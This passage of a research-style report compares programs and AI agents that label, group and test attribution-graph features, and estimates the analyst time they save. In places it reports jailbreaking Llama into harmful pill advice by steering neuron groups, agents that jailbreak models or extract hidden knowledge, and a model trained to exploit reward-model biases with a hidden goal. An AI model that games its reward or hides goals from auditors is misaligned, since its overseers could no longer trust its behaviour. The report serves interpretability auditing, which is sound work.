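Birardi and Paulo had developed the method on questions about state capitals, so they also ran it unchanged on three other subjects. They compared its groups with random features, and with the most influential features in each graph up to the same total influence:

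| Subject | Answer the model must give | Swaps tried | Program's groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | State capital | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | Author of the book a character appears in | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | First name of the painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

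The groups clearly carry useful information in the first three subjects. Their success rates again use the best combination of groups and strength for each swap, and this choice matters most for books. Amplifying and suppressing the book and author groups together worked on 66.7% of swaps, but adding the character groups cut this to 5.6%. An analyst would not know from the labels alone to leave the character groups out.

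The result for paintings is weak, and even the 18.9% success rate may be too high. One swap, meant to change the painter's name from Georges Seurat to Claude Monet, counted as a success although "Claude" never exceeded a probability of about 6% and "Georges" remained the stronger answer. The comparison with the most influential features covers only 56 of the 90 swaps. On those, the program's groups succeeded 16.1% of the time and the most influential features 7.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

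The task itself may be part of the problem. A first name such as "Claude" has many associations unrelated to painting, so it is hard to promote through features for one artist. Birardi and Paulo say that, without human-made feature groups for comparison, they can't tell whether the weaker results come from their program, the graphs or the transcoder.

A person could save more time if the groups they checked on one prompt remained valid on the next. Birardi and Paulo looked at features that appeared in the graphs for two items in the same subject, such as two US states. Among the state graphs, 76.6% of shared features stayed in the same group. Another 16.2% moved to a group with a different name, usually for a good reason. For example, between the Dallas and Oakland graphs, 15 features moved from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)". The other 7.3% changed groups without an obvious connection.

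For books, the last figure was 39.7%. Birardi and Paulo suspect that their name-matching method works poorly on literary titles and characters. Whatever the cause, an analyst working on books would have to recheck far more of the groups.

The program doesn't explain the circuit that connects its groups, and Birardi and Paulo have tested it only on two-step factual questions in Gemma-2 2B. The experiments also used code to run hundreds or thousands of interventions. Someone explaining one prompt would still have to decide which interventions would test the explanation.

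### Grouping by cause and effect

In *ADAG*, by Arora and colleagues, an analyst gives the program a set of related prompts instead of one graph. The program traces every prompt, then forms one set of groups and labels for all of them. The paper's experiments use MLP neurons, but the method could also work with other kinds of feature.

The method addresses a weakness in the evidence analysts usually read. Example texts show the word where a neuron is active, but the cause may be much earlier in the text. Arora and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activity only in the first three layers. The output tokens that analysts check can also mislead, because a neuron may affect a token well after the one where it is active.

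The program therefore calculates two lists of numbers for each neuron on each prompt, which together form its attribution profile. The first list gives the contribution of each token in the prompt to the neuron's activity. The second gives the neuron's contribution to each of the most likely output tokens. If *m* is the neuron's activity, *xᵢ* is the vector that represents token *i* and *yⱼ* is the model's score for output token *j*, the entries are:

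*Input attribution from token i = xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ*

*Output contribution to token j = m × ∂yⱼ/∂m*

Each derivative measures how much one quantity would change if the other changed slightly. A neuron that detects "Dallas" and promotes "Austin" would have a large input entry for "Dallas" and a large output entry for "Austin".

Next, the program compares every pair of neurons. It calculates the similarity of their input lists and of their output lists, treating negative values as zero, and combines the two with a harmonic mean. If two neurons score 0.9 for input and 0.1 for output, their harmonic mean is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. Two neurons therefore get a high combined score only if they respond to similar things and have similar effects. The program averages this score over the prompts in which both neurons appear.

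Spectral clustering, a standard method for dividing a network into closely connected parts, then turns these similarities into groups. With 16 groups, only 0.1% of feature pairs within a group had completely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14.4% for k-means, a more common clustering method. Grouping opposites together would be a problem for an analyst because their effects could cancel out in an intervention.

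Language models then write several candidate descriptions of what activates each group and of what the group promotes. To score a candidate, another language model reads it and predicts the numbers in the group's profile. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual numbers, and the program keeps the highest-scoring description of each kind. Finally, Claude Opus 4.6 condenses the two into a short label.

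### ADAG's experiments

Arora and colleagues compared the generated descriptions with an expert's, using eight manually selected groups for the Dallas question. The expert saw the same examples as the language model. For inputs, the average scores were almost equal, at 0.779 for the expert and 0.774 for the language model. For outputs, the language model scored higher, at 0.812 compared with the expert's 0.648.

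The comparison involved only one expert, and the language model's score came from the best of 20 attempts at each description. The expert's score apparently wasn't selected this way. A language model also did the scoring, and it may predict numbers more accurately from descriptions that another language model wrote. Still, the results suggest that an analyst doesn't need to write the first draft of a description.

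The researchers then ran the full program on questions about state capitals, with 64 groups. For the Dallas question, Llama gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled "capital city first token" changed the answer to "Texas", and switching off "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" to 52.7%. These effects fit the labels and agree with earlier findings.

The program also returned many groups that have little effect on the answer. The paper lists the effect of switching off 25 groups for the Dallas question, and in 22 cases "Austin" kept a probability of at least 94%. Several of these groups were labelled with other places, such as "Iowa Cedar Rapids" and "Hawaii Hilo". An analyst would still have to find the few groups that produce the answer, though a program can run the interventions that identify them.

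The results were cleaner in Qwen3 32B, which has about four times as many parameters. Switching off a group labelled "Austin Dallas capital" reduced the probability of "Austin" to 2.6%, while switching off most other groups left it above 99%. Qwen3 32B is the largest model in the three papers, so this result suggests that automated grouping doesn't necessarily get harder as models grow.

The second experiment was closer to a case an auditor might investigate. Llama sometimes gives dangerous advice when a user in a hurry has forgotten which of five leftover pills to take. Arora and colleagues gave the program reworded versions of this prompt and asked it for 20 groups. They then changed the activity of each group and collected 50 answers each time.

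Without any change, 28% of the answers were harmful. Switching off a group of 13 neurons that respond to the word "pills" raised this to 88%, so these neurons normally help the model answer safely. Doubling the activations of a group of 23 neurons that respond to "ridiculous", a word the user applies to the model's earlier advice, raised it to 90%. The program found these two words, which strongly influence the jailbreak, without a person reading any neuron. However, about a fifth of the answers became incoherent when the "pills" group was off, so the change also damaged the model in other ways.

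Some of the labels would have misled an analyst. Doubling a group called "safety refusal trigger" raised the share of harmful answers to 66%, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" raised it to 56%. An analyst going by the labels would expect both changes to make the model safer. These groups may still be sound, but an analyst needs to see the intervention results before relying on their labels.

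Labels for the same group can also vary, as they sometimes do between the paper's two sets for the state-capital experiment. One group is "not[factual city answers]" in the first set and "not[Phoenix Arizona]" in the second, where "not" means that the group suppresses what is in brackets. An analyst would expect the group to matter for every state from the first label, but mainly for Arizona from the second.

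Besides checking labels, a person has to assemble the related prompts and choose the number of groups. Arora and colleagues used 20 groups for the jailbreak, 64 for the capitals and 256 for addition. Too few groups may combine different mechanisms, and too many may split one mechanism across several groups.

### Choosing among the three

| | *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* | Birardi and Paulo | *ADAG* |
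|---|---|---|---|
| Input | One graph, with example texts and output tokens for each feature | One graph and four or five test prompts | A set of related prompts |
| Basis for groups | Language model's judgement | Fixed thresholds | Similarity of causes and effects |
| Reported cost | About $0.05 to $0.60 per graph | 14–24 minutes on one graphics chip per circuit | About 6 hours on four chips to trace 10,000 prompts |
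| Models tested | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B |
| Checking a decision | Read the descriptions and rerun with new instructions | Find the rule that applied and change it | Compare profiles and rerun with another number of groups |

The reported figures cover different work, so they don't show which program uses the least time or money. Birardi and Paulo's time covers the whole process for one circuit except the swap tests. At that rate, 1,000 circuits would take 233 to 400 hours of computing. ADAG's six hours cover only the tracing, and the paper gives no price for the language models that write and score the descriptions.

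For a single unfamiliar prompt, the first program is the easiest to use because it needs only the graph and information that Neuronpedia already provides. Birardi and Paulo's method suits an analyst who has to defend each grouping decision, as an auditor might. With ADAG, an analyst can't trace a group to one rule, because each neuron's group depends on its similarity to all the others. But the analyst can reuse one set of labels across many related prompts, which could save time in an audit that explains ten prompts for each behaviour.

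How much time any of them saves is still unknown. Arora and colleagues came closest to the conditions needed to measure this by having an expert and a language model describe the same eight groups from the same evidence. They published the scores for both but not how long the expert took.

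## Reading fewer graphs

Automatic labels can shorten the work on a graph, but a person still has to study every graph that matters. An analyst could save more time by skipping whole graphs, or the parts that an earlier analysis already covers. Researchers have tried or proposed several ways to do this, but none seem to have measured how many analyst hours they save.

### Filtering graphs before anyone reads them

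In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu ran their grouping program on 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text. Each prompt stopped mid-sentence after 8 to 15 words, and half also included the previous sentence. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then used the named groups in each graph and a sample of feature descriptions to score the graph from 1 to 10 on five criteria, including whether a hidden concept linked the prompt to the output, whether several answers competed, and whether the mechanism would surprise a knowledgeable person. The researchers used the scores to pick ten graphs to read, and found two of them interesting.

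One was for the prompt "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma-2 2B continued with "Fork". Many features for rivers and streams were active, although the prompt doesn't mention water. When the researchers let the model keep writing, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River", so they suggest it was already planning to name a river. A simpler explanation is that "North Fork" is usually part of a river's name, so river features might help to predict "Fork" without any plan for the words after it.

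The other prompt was "Internationally, La Maison en Petits Cubes won the Academy Award for Best", which the model completed with "Animated". The most likely next words all belonged to different award categories, and the graph had a separate group for each. This suggests the model was promoting several possible answers at once. The researchers report no interventions on either graph, so both findings are still hypotheses.

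Reading ten graphs at two hours each takes 20 analyst hours, instead of 2,000 for all 1,000. Two of the ten were interesting, which works out to ten hours per interesting graph. But nobody is reported to have read the other 990, so it's unknown how many interesting graphs the filter missed. The filter may have done no better than chance, since ten graphs picked at random would also contain about two interesting ones if a fifth of all the graphs were interesting.

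Reading a random sample of the rejected graphs would answer both questions. Suppose an analyst reads 50 of the 990 and finds one that is interesting. That rate of 2% suggests about 20 interesting graphs among all the rejects, so the filter would have selected only two of about 22. If the analyst finds none, the rejects could still contain up to about 56 interesting graphs, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to eight would require reading 300 rejected graphs and finding none interesting, which would take 600 analyst hours. The ten selected graphs should be mixed into the sample unlabeled, because an analyst who knows that a graph was rejected may be quicker to call it uninteresting.

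Patel, Zhang and Hu kept only prompts where the model's most likely next word matched the real article, so graphs of the model's mistakes were likely to be missing from the start. This makes sense in a search for interesting mechanisms, but an auditor would often care most about the prompts the model got wrong.

The filter also depends on the names of the groups. When the researchers ran the same program on about 200 addition problems, only 12 of the 1,885 groups had names that described a step in the arithmetic. Most were named after a digit or another part of the prompt. Names such as "plus sign" don't show how the model adds, so a language model given only those names has no basis for picking out the graph.

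### Reusing labels

If an analyst saves the label of each feature, nobody should have to read that feature from scratch when it appears in another graph. The first prompt is then a fixed cost, and each further prompt costs less:

*Total time = time for the first prompt + number of further prompts × time for each further prompt*

Suppose the first prompt takes the two hours budgeted earlier, of which 50 minutes go to labelling 100 features. If 60 of the 100 features on each further prompt already have labels, labelling takes 20 minutes and the whole prompt takes 90. Ten prompts then take 15.5 hours instead of 20. The overlaps in this table are assumptions:

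| Features already labelled | Time for each further prompt | Time for ten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 minutes | 20 hours |
| 30% | 105 minutes | 17.8 hours |
| 60% | 90 minutes | 15.5 hours |
| 90% | 75 minutes | 13.3 hours |

Even if every feature already had a label, ten prompts would take 12.5 hours, because the analyst would still spend 70 minutes on the other steps for each prompt. Reusing labels therefore saves the most when an analyst reads many features per graph and the other steps go quickly.

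After explaining how Claude 3.5 Haiku got from Dallas to Austin, Lindsey and colleagues repeated the analysis with Oakland and got a diagram of the same shape, with "Oakland", "California" and "say Sacramento" in place of "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin". The groups "capital" and "say a capital" could carry over, so two of the five groups may have needed little new reading. An analyst who had just finished the Dallas graph would at least know what to look for in the other three. The researchers don't say how many features the two graphs share or how long the second analysis took.

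The Dallas diagram is a less useful guide to less similar prompts. Lindsey and colleagues also swapped in features for places that are not US states, but had to activate them more strongly to change the answer. They suggest that these features fit less naturally into the mechanism for states.

A saved label can also be wrong for the next prompt. One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responds to text about law and government in Texas. The legal part hardly matters for naming the capital, so an analyst might save the feature as "Texas". On a question about Texas courts, the legal part could be the reason the feature matters. Birardi and Paulo's program gave some features different names on the Dallas and Oakland prompts. It would be safer to save a full description of what activates each feature and decide its role again on each prompt. That takes some time, but probably less than fixing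 every graph that used a bad label.

### Merging graphs from many prompts

An analyst who reuses labels still ends up with a separate explanation for each prompt. In their 2025 landscape report, Lindsey and colleagues propose merging graphs to get a more general account of how a model does a task, but they list how to merge them as an open question.

In the simplest method, a program would count how often each feature, and each connection between features, appears in the graphs for a set of related prompts. It would keep the ones that appear in most of the graphs and average their strengths. The analyst would read the single merged graph. If that took four hours, twice as long as an ordinary graph, a set of ten prompts would take four hours to read instead of 20.

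Keeping only common features would work badly on the state capitals. The "capital" features might appear in every graph, but the features for a particular state, such as Texas, would appear mainly in the graphs for cities in that state. The merged graph would therefore lose the state, which is the step that makes the mechanism interesting. To keep it, someone or some program has to group features that play the same role before merging the graphs, for example by combining "Texas" and "California" into something like "the state that contains the city".

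Merging graphs can also show a mechanism that the model never uses. If a model answers half of the prompts by one route and half by another, the average shows both routes working together at half strength. The analyst should check a merged account against some of the original graphs and against prompts outside the merge. Conversely, Lindsey and colleagues point out in their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that a transcoder may split one concept into several features, so two graphs with no features in common may still show the same mechanism.

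As of 2026, work on this is at an early stage. ADAG forms one set of groups for many related prompts, but a person still has to work out the mechanism. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) releases a tool that pools a feature's scores over different wordings of the same fact, but does not evaluate the tool.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces graphs back from a concept instead of an output token. The researchers trained a simple detector for each of four concepts (toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness) and traced what contributed to its output. An auditor who wanted to know why a model treats a statement as false might then read one graph for that judgement instead of one for every token of the model's reply. But the auditor has to choose the concept in advance, and each detector needed 10,000 example texts. The researchers also limited the texts to 60 tokens to make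 the graphs easier to interpret.

### Comparing the shapes of graphs

A program can also compare graphs only by how their nodes connect, without knowing what any feature means. Network-motif analysis, a method from biology, counts small patterns of connections and checks whether they are more common than in randomly rewired networks of the same size. One such pattern is the feedforward loop, in which A affects C both directly and through B. Lindsey and colleagues noticed it in the Dallas graph, where "Texas" promotes the answer "Austin" both directly and through "say Austin".

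In early, informal counts on public graphs, feedforward loops were far more common than expected by chance on every type of task tried. This supports what Lindsey and colleagues saw by eye, but it does little to reduce the reading. If nearly every graph has the pattern, an analyst can't use it to choose which graphs to open. A graph with unusually few loops might deserve a closer look, but nobody seems to have tested whether such graphs are more interesting than the rest. Some of the loops may also come from the method, since a cross-layer transcoder lets a feature write directly to every later layer.

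A graph's shape may be more useful for the narrower question of whether a step in a model's reasoning is correct. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) built an attribution graph for each step of a model's written reasoning, measured the graph's structure, and trained a classifier to predict from those measurements whether the step was correct. If the predictions are good enough, an analyst could read only the graphs of the steps that are probably wrong, but would still have to find out what went wrong in them.

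### Removing the expected features

Much of what remains in a graph is unsurprising. Lindsey and colleagues write that a large fraction of the active features and connections on a typical prompt are "boring", meaning they play a basic and obvious role. On addition problems, for example, many features represent only that the prompt is about maths, and many others make the model more likely to produce some number. The model needs these features, but they don't explain why it gives one number rather than another.

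An analyst could compare the graph with one for a matched prompt, which differs only in the detail under study, and remove the features that are about equally active in both. Those features can't explain why the two answers differ. For the prompts about Dallas and Oakland, this would remove "capital" and "say a capital", and leave the cities, the states and the features that promote each answer.

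In the closest published test, Friedman and Song kept the prompt the same and changed the model. They used MEMIT, a method for rewriting a fact in a model's weights, to make Gemma-2 2B place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and compared the graphs from before and after the edit. The features that disappeared included one that responds to "Grand Palais at Paris" and another about the French Revolution. The new features included some for Roman antiquity and the popes.

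Simply comparing the graphs before and after an edit removed very little from the analyst's reading. Over 500 edits of this kind, new features made up 94.4% of the graph after the edit, and features that had disappeared made up 27.2% of the graph before it. Friedman and Song therefore measured how much activations changed on prompts about other subjects, which the edit should not affect, and counted only features whose change exceeded 99% of those background changes. This cut the shares to 14.0% and 3.2%. If the same shares applied to graphs of 585 features, the analyst would have about 100 features to read. At 30 seconds each, that would take 50 minutes, compared with almost five hours for one full graph.

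The shorter list was only partly better than a simple ranking by influence. For 24 edits, Friedman and Song took the top 5% of the features that passed the minimum and changed their activity in the unedited model. Changing the features linked to the new answer raised its score by 8.2 points, compared with 4.9 for the same number of the graph's most influential features. But changing the features linked to the old answer lowered its score by only 24.8 points, compared with 35.3 for the most influential ones.

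Editing the model also causes two problems. Some features changed in as many as 12 of 25 edits and had no clear meaning, and a few of them probably reflected the act of editing rather than the edited fact. The transcoder also fitted the edited model less well. The replacement score typically fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact but hardly changed on others. Comparing two prompts in an unchanged model avoids both problems. The drop in the score suggests that reusing labels after a developer updates a model may be risky.

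Any comparison can remove features that matter. For example, the "say a capital" features are active for both Dallas and Oakland. They explain why the answer is a capital, but not why it is Austin rather than Sacramento. An analyst has to know which of these the comparison can explain.

For an auditor, the most serious risk in comparing conversations is removing a feature that is always active. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model deliberately trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes, even where it doesn't belong. The researchers expected features for these biases to be active only when a bias was relevant, but the features were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant. Comparing two conversations would have cancelled them out, and the analyst would have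 lost the evidence of the hidden goal.

An analyst can reduce this risk by collapsing the shared features into one labelled box instead of deleting them. The box keeps its connections and still counts towards the completeness score, so anyone can see how much of the answer depends on it. The analyst can then read a random sample of the features in the box, or compare the prompt with a second one in a different format. For the reward-model biases, testing the same request as plain text, without the user and assistant roles, might have shown that the features depended on the conversation format.

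## Checking automated explanations and the limit on time saved

Automating a step can save at most the time analysts now spend on it. In the illustrative two-hour budget, labelling and grouping take 70 of the 120 minutes. If a program did both instantly, the analyst would still need 50 minutes for the other steps, so the work would go 2.4 times as fast. If the analyst also spent ten minutes checking the program's labels, the work would go only twice as fast.

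*Speed-up = original time ÷ (time for the remaining steps + checking time)*

The result depends heavily on how much of the original time the two steps took. The shares in this table are assumptions, applied to the same two hours:

| Share of time spent on labelling and grouping | Minutes left | Speed-up without checking | Speed-up with ten minutes of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 72 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
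| 58% (the illustrative budget) | 50 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 75% | 30 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 12 | 10 | 5.5 |

The true share of time spent on labelling and grouping is therefore the number to measure, and nobody appears to have published it. A team could calculate it from time logs of ordinary manual analyses, without trying any program. It will vary from prompt to prompt. In the earlier example where two hypotheses failed before a third succeeded, labelling and grouping still took only 70 of the 200 minutes, so removing them would make that analysis about 1.5 times as fast.

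A program can also make the remaining steps slower. When the program in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* ran on full graphs, it grouped about six times as many features as the human annotators did. An analyst tracing paths through the larger groups has more to look at, so the team should also time whole analyses that use the program.

### Labels that score well but explain little

Patel, Zhang and Hu tested their program on addition because earlier research had found part of the mechanism, namely the separate paths for the last digit and the rough size of the sum. The program's groups showed neither path. The groups in the graphs for 114 + 405 and 60 + 90 had names such as "plus sign", "digit tokens", "year digits" and "digits and currency".

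Hardly any of the group names described a step in the arithmetic. A language model classified 65% of them as naming a piece of the prompt and 29% as promoting a number. Yet on 20 of the addition graphs, the groups scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection, both well above chance. Patel, Zhang and Hu conclude that the scores measure whether a group's members belong together, which can be true even if the group reveals nothing about the mechanism.

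They could see the failure because they knew what the groups should have shown. An analyst with an unfamiliar prompt can instead try to predict from the group names how the output would change if the prompt changed slightly. This check takes a few minutes and needs no experiment. Names like "plus sign" and "digit tokens" are too coarse for predicting what happens when 405 becomes 406.

A group can also have a specific, plausible name but hardly affect the answer, as ADAG reports for the Dallas question. Researchers can detect this kind of error only by running an intervention.

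Other errors come from the graph, and better labels can't fix them. If most of the influence on the output passes through error nodes, as it did for the malware request in scrambled spelling, the program has nothing useful to label. The analyst can spot this problem from a low replacement score before starting to read. Attention is harder to check because the graph holds it fixed and doesn't count it as error. A graph can therefore score well and still leave out why the model attended to one word rather than another, as happened in the "Aunt Sally" example. For each explanation, the analyst has to check whether the answer depended on which word the model attended to.

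### Random models and random controls

A more general reason to distrust automated scores comes from *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A random model has learned nothing, so its features can't reflect learned computation.

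For each sparse autoencoder, a language model described 100 randomly chosen features. It then used each description to judge whether someone had marked the right words in a set of texts. In the largest model tested, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers. The smallest models were a partial exception, with noticeably lower scores for the random versions. In a control where each word got a new random representation every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

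Heap and colleagues found a likely reason. Features in the random models tended to be active on one or a few specific words, which makes them easy to describe. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. An analyst can't tell from an average score which kind of feature the program has described.

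The experiment used sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, and it doesn't show that any particular label is wrong. But it means that an auditor shouldn't accept a set of labels just because their average score is high.

Birardi and Paulo designed their intervention tests partly in response. For every swap of one answer for another, they built a control set of random features with the same number in each layer as the labelled set. They drew these features from outside all the groups related to the subject, and searched for a good intervention strength in the same way for both sets. Since the sets had the same number of features in each layer, the large difference in their success on the state capitals must come from which features the program had chosen. Birardi and Paulo also let attention change freely during the intervention, so the calculation did not force the result.

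The swaps are good evidence that the labels pick out something real, but weaker evidence that an explanation is right, because some of them changed only the features for the answer itself. Amplifying "Austin" features until the model answers "Austin" shows that they promote the word, but not that the model normally reaches it through Texas. To test that step, an analyst has to intervene on the Texas features alone.

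### Agents that run the experiments

Programs that only label and group leave the tracing and testing to a person. Several teams in 2026 gave those steps to AI agents, which are language models that can call software tools and decide what to do next.

*Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026), presented at two workshops of the machine-learning conference ICML, describes such a system. A user asks a question in plain English, such as whether a prediction relies on irrelevant features, and a group of agents answers it by following connections through the attribution graph. The agents need no extra training, only written instructions and tools for each task. The tools can include one for changing the activity of transcoder features.

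Tan and colleagues tried the system on three tasks:

- finding irrelevant features that a probe relies on
- getting hidden knowledge out of models trained not to reveal it
- jailbreaking a model by intervening on its features

On all three tasks, Tan and colleagues report that the system matched or outperformed task-specific methods that don't use the attribution graph. Their abstract gives no accuracy figures, running times or costs. In it, they write that experts need "hours of manual analysis" to turn a graph into a safety-relevant insight, but this is the problem the system is meant to solve, not a measured saving.

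The comparison with methods that ignore the graph is the right one because Karvonen and colleagues found that three other interpretability tools gave an agent no advantage over reading the conversation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, cites that result and describes making such tools clearly useful to agents as an open challenge.

Two other studies tested agents on the full loop of forming a hypothesis, intervening and revising. Both gave the agent a circuit that researchers had already located. The circuits were made up of attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) and MLP layers rather than transcoder features.

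In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 against six circuit analyses from the research literature. The agent studied one component at a time, listing three to five hypotheses and choosing experiments to distinguish between them. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Another language model then judged whether its explanations matched the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than the same model working from a fixed set of results in a single pass.

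That comparison may be weak evidence about either system. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about one of the circuits without letting it run anything, it listed the attention heads and their roles from memory. It had not mentioned recognising the task while working on it. The agent's accuracy on that circuit dropped sharply when noise made up more than 70% of the results, so it did use its evidence to some extent.

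Some of the published answers were also doubtful. Earlier researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous word, but in a check on 150 texts, the head attended most to that word only 42% of the time. An auditor who tests a program on famous circuits, including the Dallas one, faces both problems.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested an agent called HyVE on 163 components from 84 small models. Other researchers had trained these models to carry out known programs, such as counting or sorting, so the correct role of each component follows from the program. HyVE observes a component, proposes a role, then writes and runs code to test it. It gets up to three hypotheses per component.

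| Model running the agent | Component roles correct | Task descriptions correct | Code runs without errors | Cost per circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | $1.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | $0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | $0.92 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | Run on own hardware |

The component scores overstate how well the agent did, because it only has to choose among five roles, and always choosing the most common one would be right 44% of the time. Written descriptions of the components scored lower, with a best average of 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent's cost is negligible compared with an analyst's pay, but Khan and colleagues did not measure how long a person would need to do the same work or to check the agent's.

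The three stronger models rarely had trouble forming a hypothesis. More often, the agent planned a test that covered only part of its claim, or its code failed. Human raters judged GPT-5.4's plans the soundest, but almost half of its attempts to run code ended in an error. When HyVE runs out of attempts, it keeps its latest hypothesis as a tentative explanation, so readers need to know which explanations passed a test.

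A reader may not be able to tell from a finished explanation how the agent reached it. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It described the overall task correctly as often as HyVE did with the same underlying model. But it ran an intervention in only 15 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and guessed from the examples without loading the model in the other four.

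A final test used a real language model, Llama-3-8B, adding three numbers. The circuit had ten components, including four that seemed important but had little effect when removed. Human raters judged eight of Claude Sonnet 4.6's descriptions correct and two partly correct. They judged seven of Gemini 3.1 Pro's ten descriptions wrong, although it had done best at describing the small models' tasks. Gemini often treated a component as a cause because the component's output pointed towards the right answer.

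An analyst who stopped after one intervention would have called one attention head in that circuit irrelevant. Removing it alone made no difference, which would normally count against the claim that it carries the third number. But two stronger heads do the same job, and with both of them off, removing this one cut the model's accuracy from 41% to 12%. Claude's first hypothesis failed the test, and the agent then worked out that the head was a backup.

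Other systems take a similar approach. *Mechanist* (2026) divides the work among four agents and has GPT-5.4 review whether to revise the hypothesis or the experiment. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) runs repeated tests on single features and names circuits as a possible extension. A review by another language model takes no analyst time, but the reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent.

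The more of the work an agent does, the more the time saved depends on how long checking takes. If an agent did everything in the two-hour budget except the write-up, the analyst's time would fall to ten minutes, a speed-up of 12. If a person then spent 40 minutes checking each explanation, the speed-up would fall to 2.4, the same as if only labelling took no analyst time and nobody checked the labels.

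### A procedure for checking a batch

A team with many automated explanations can check a random sample and use the number of errors to decide whether to accept the rest. It should decide what counts as an error before looking at any results. A reasonable rule is that an explanation fails if the change it predicts doesn't occur on new prompts, or if random features produce that change about as often.

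For each explanation in the sample, the analyst would:

1. Read it alongside the graph, checking the labels of the features it depends on most, the replacement score and whether attention could matter.
2. Write two or three new prompts that should use the same mechanism, and record what each intervention should do.
3. Have a program run the interventions on those prompts, and run the same number with matched random features.
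4. Compare the results with the predictions and record a pass or a failure.

The analyst needs new prompts because an agent may have tried many settings until one worked on the original prompt. For the Dallas explanation, the analyst could use a reworded question about Dallas and a question about Houston, and predict that swapping Texas features for California ones will produce "Sacramento" on both. If an intervention has no effect, the analyst should look for backup components before recording a failure.

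The size of the sample depends on the error rate that the team can tolerate. If a share *e* of the explanations is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no errors is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The team needs a sample large enough to make that chance 5% or less. The hours below assume 40 minutes per explanation, which nobody has measured:

| Highest error rate tolerated | Sample needed if it contains no errors | Analyst hours |
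|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 19 |
| 5% | 59 | 39 |
| 2% | 149 | 99 |
| 1% | 299 | 199 |

If the team wants to allow one error in the sample, it has to decide this in advance. At a tolerated error rate of 5%, the sample then grows from 59 explanations to 93. Adding explanations after an error turns up, and stopping when the numbers look acceptable, would make the test too easy to pass.

A sample of the whole batch can hide a kind of prompt on which the program always fails. If 3% of the prompts are arithmetic and every explanation of them is wrong, the batch could still pass at 5%. Birardi and Paulo's success rates ranged from 18.9% for painters to 77.8% for authors, so large differences between kinds of prompt are realistic. Sampling each kind separately avoids the problem but multiplies the hours of checking. A batch of 1,000 that passes at 5% could still contain almost 50 wrong explanations,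 so a person should check any explanation that an important decision depends on, whether or not it was in the sample.

Suppose an agent has produced 1,000 explanations that would each take two hours by hand, or 2,000 hours in total. The team tolerates a 5% error rate and checks 59 of them, which takes 39 hours. If all 59 pass, the team can accept the batch, saving nearly all of the 2,000 hours.

Current agents would probably fail this test. Even if the agent were right 83% of the time, the best rate for task descriptions in Khan and colleagues' small models, the sample would contain about ten errors. The team would then have to check all 1,000 explanations, which would take 667 hours including the original sample. If the checks caught every error, the team would find about 170 wrong explanations and spend another 340 hours redoing them by hand. The total would be about 1,007 hours, a speed-up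 of 2. On the same assumptions, using an agent that was right less than a third of the time would take longer than doing all the explanations by hand.
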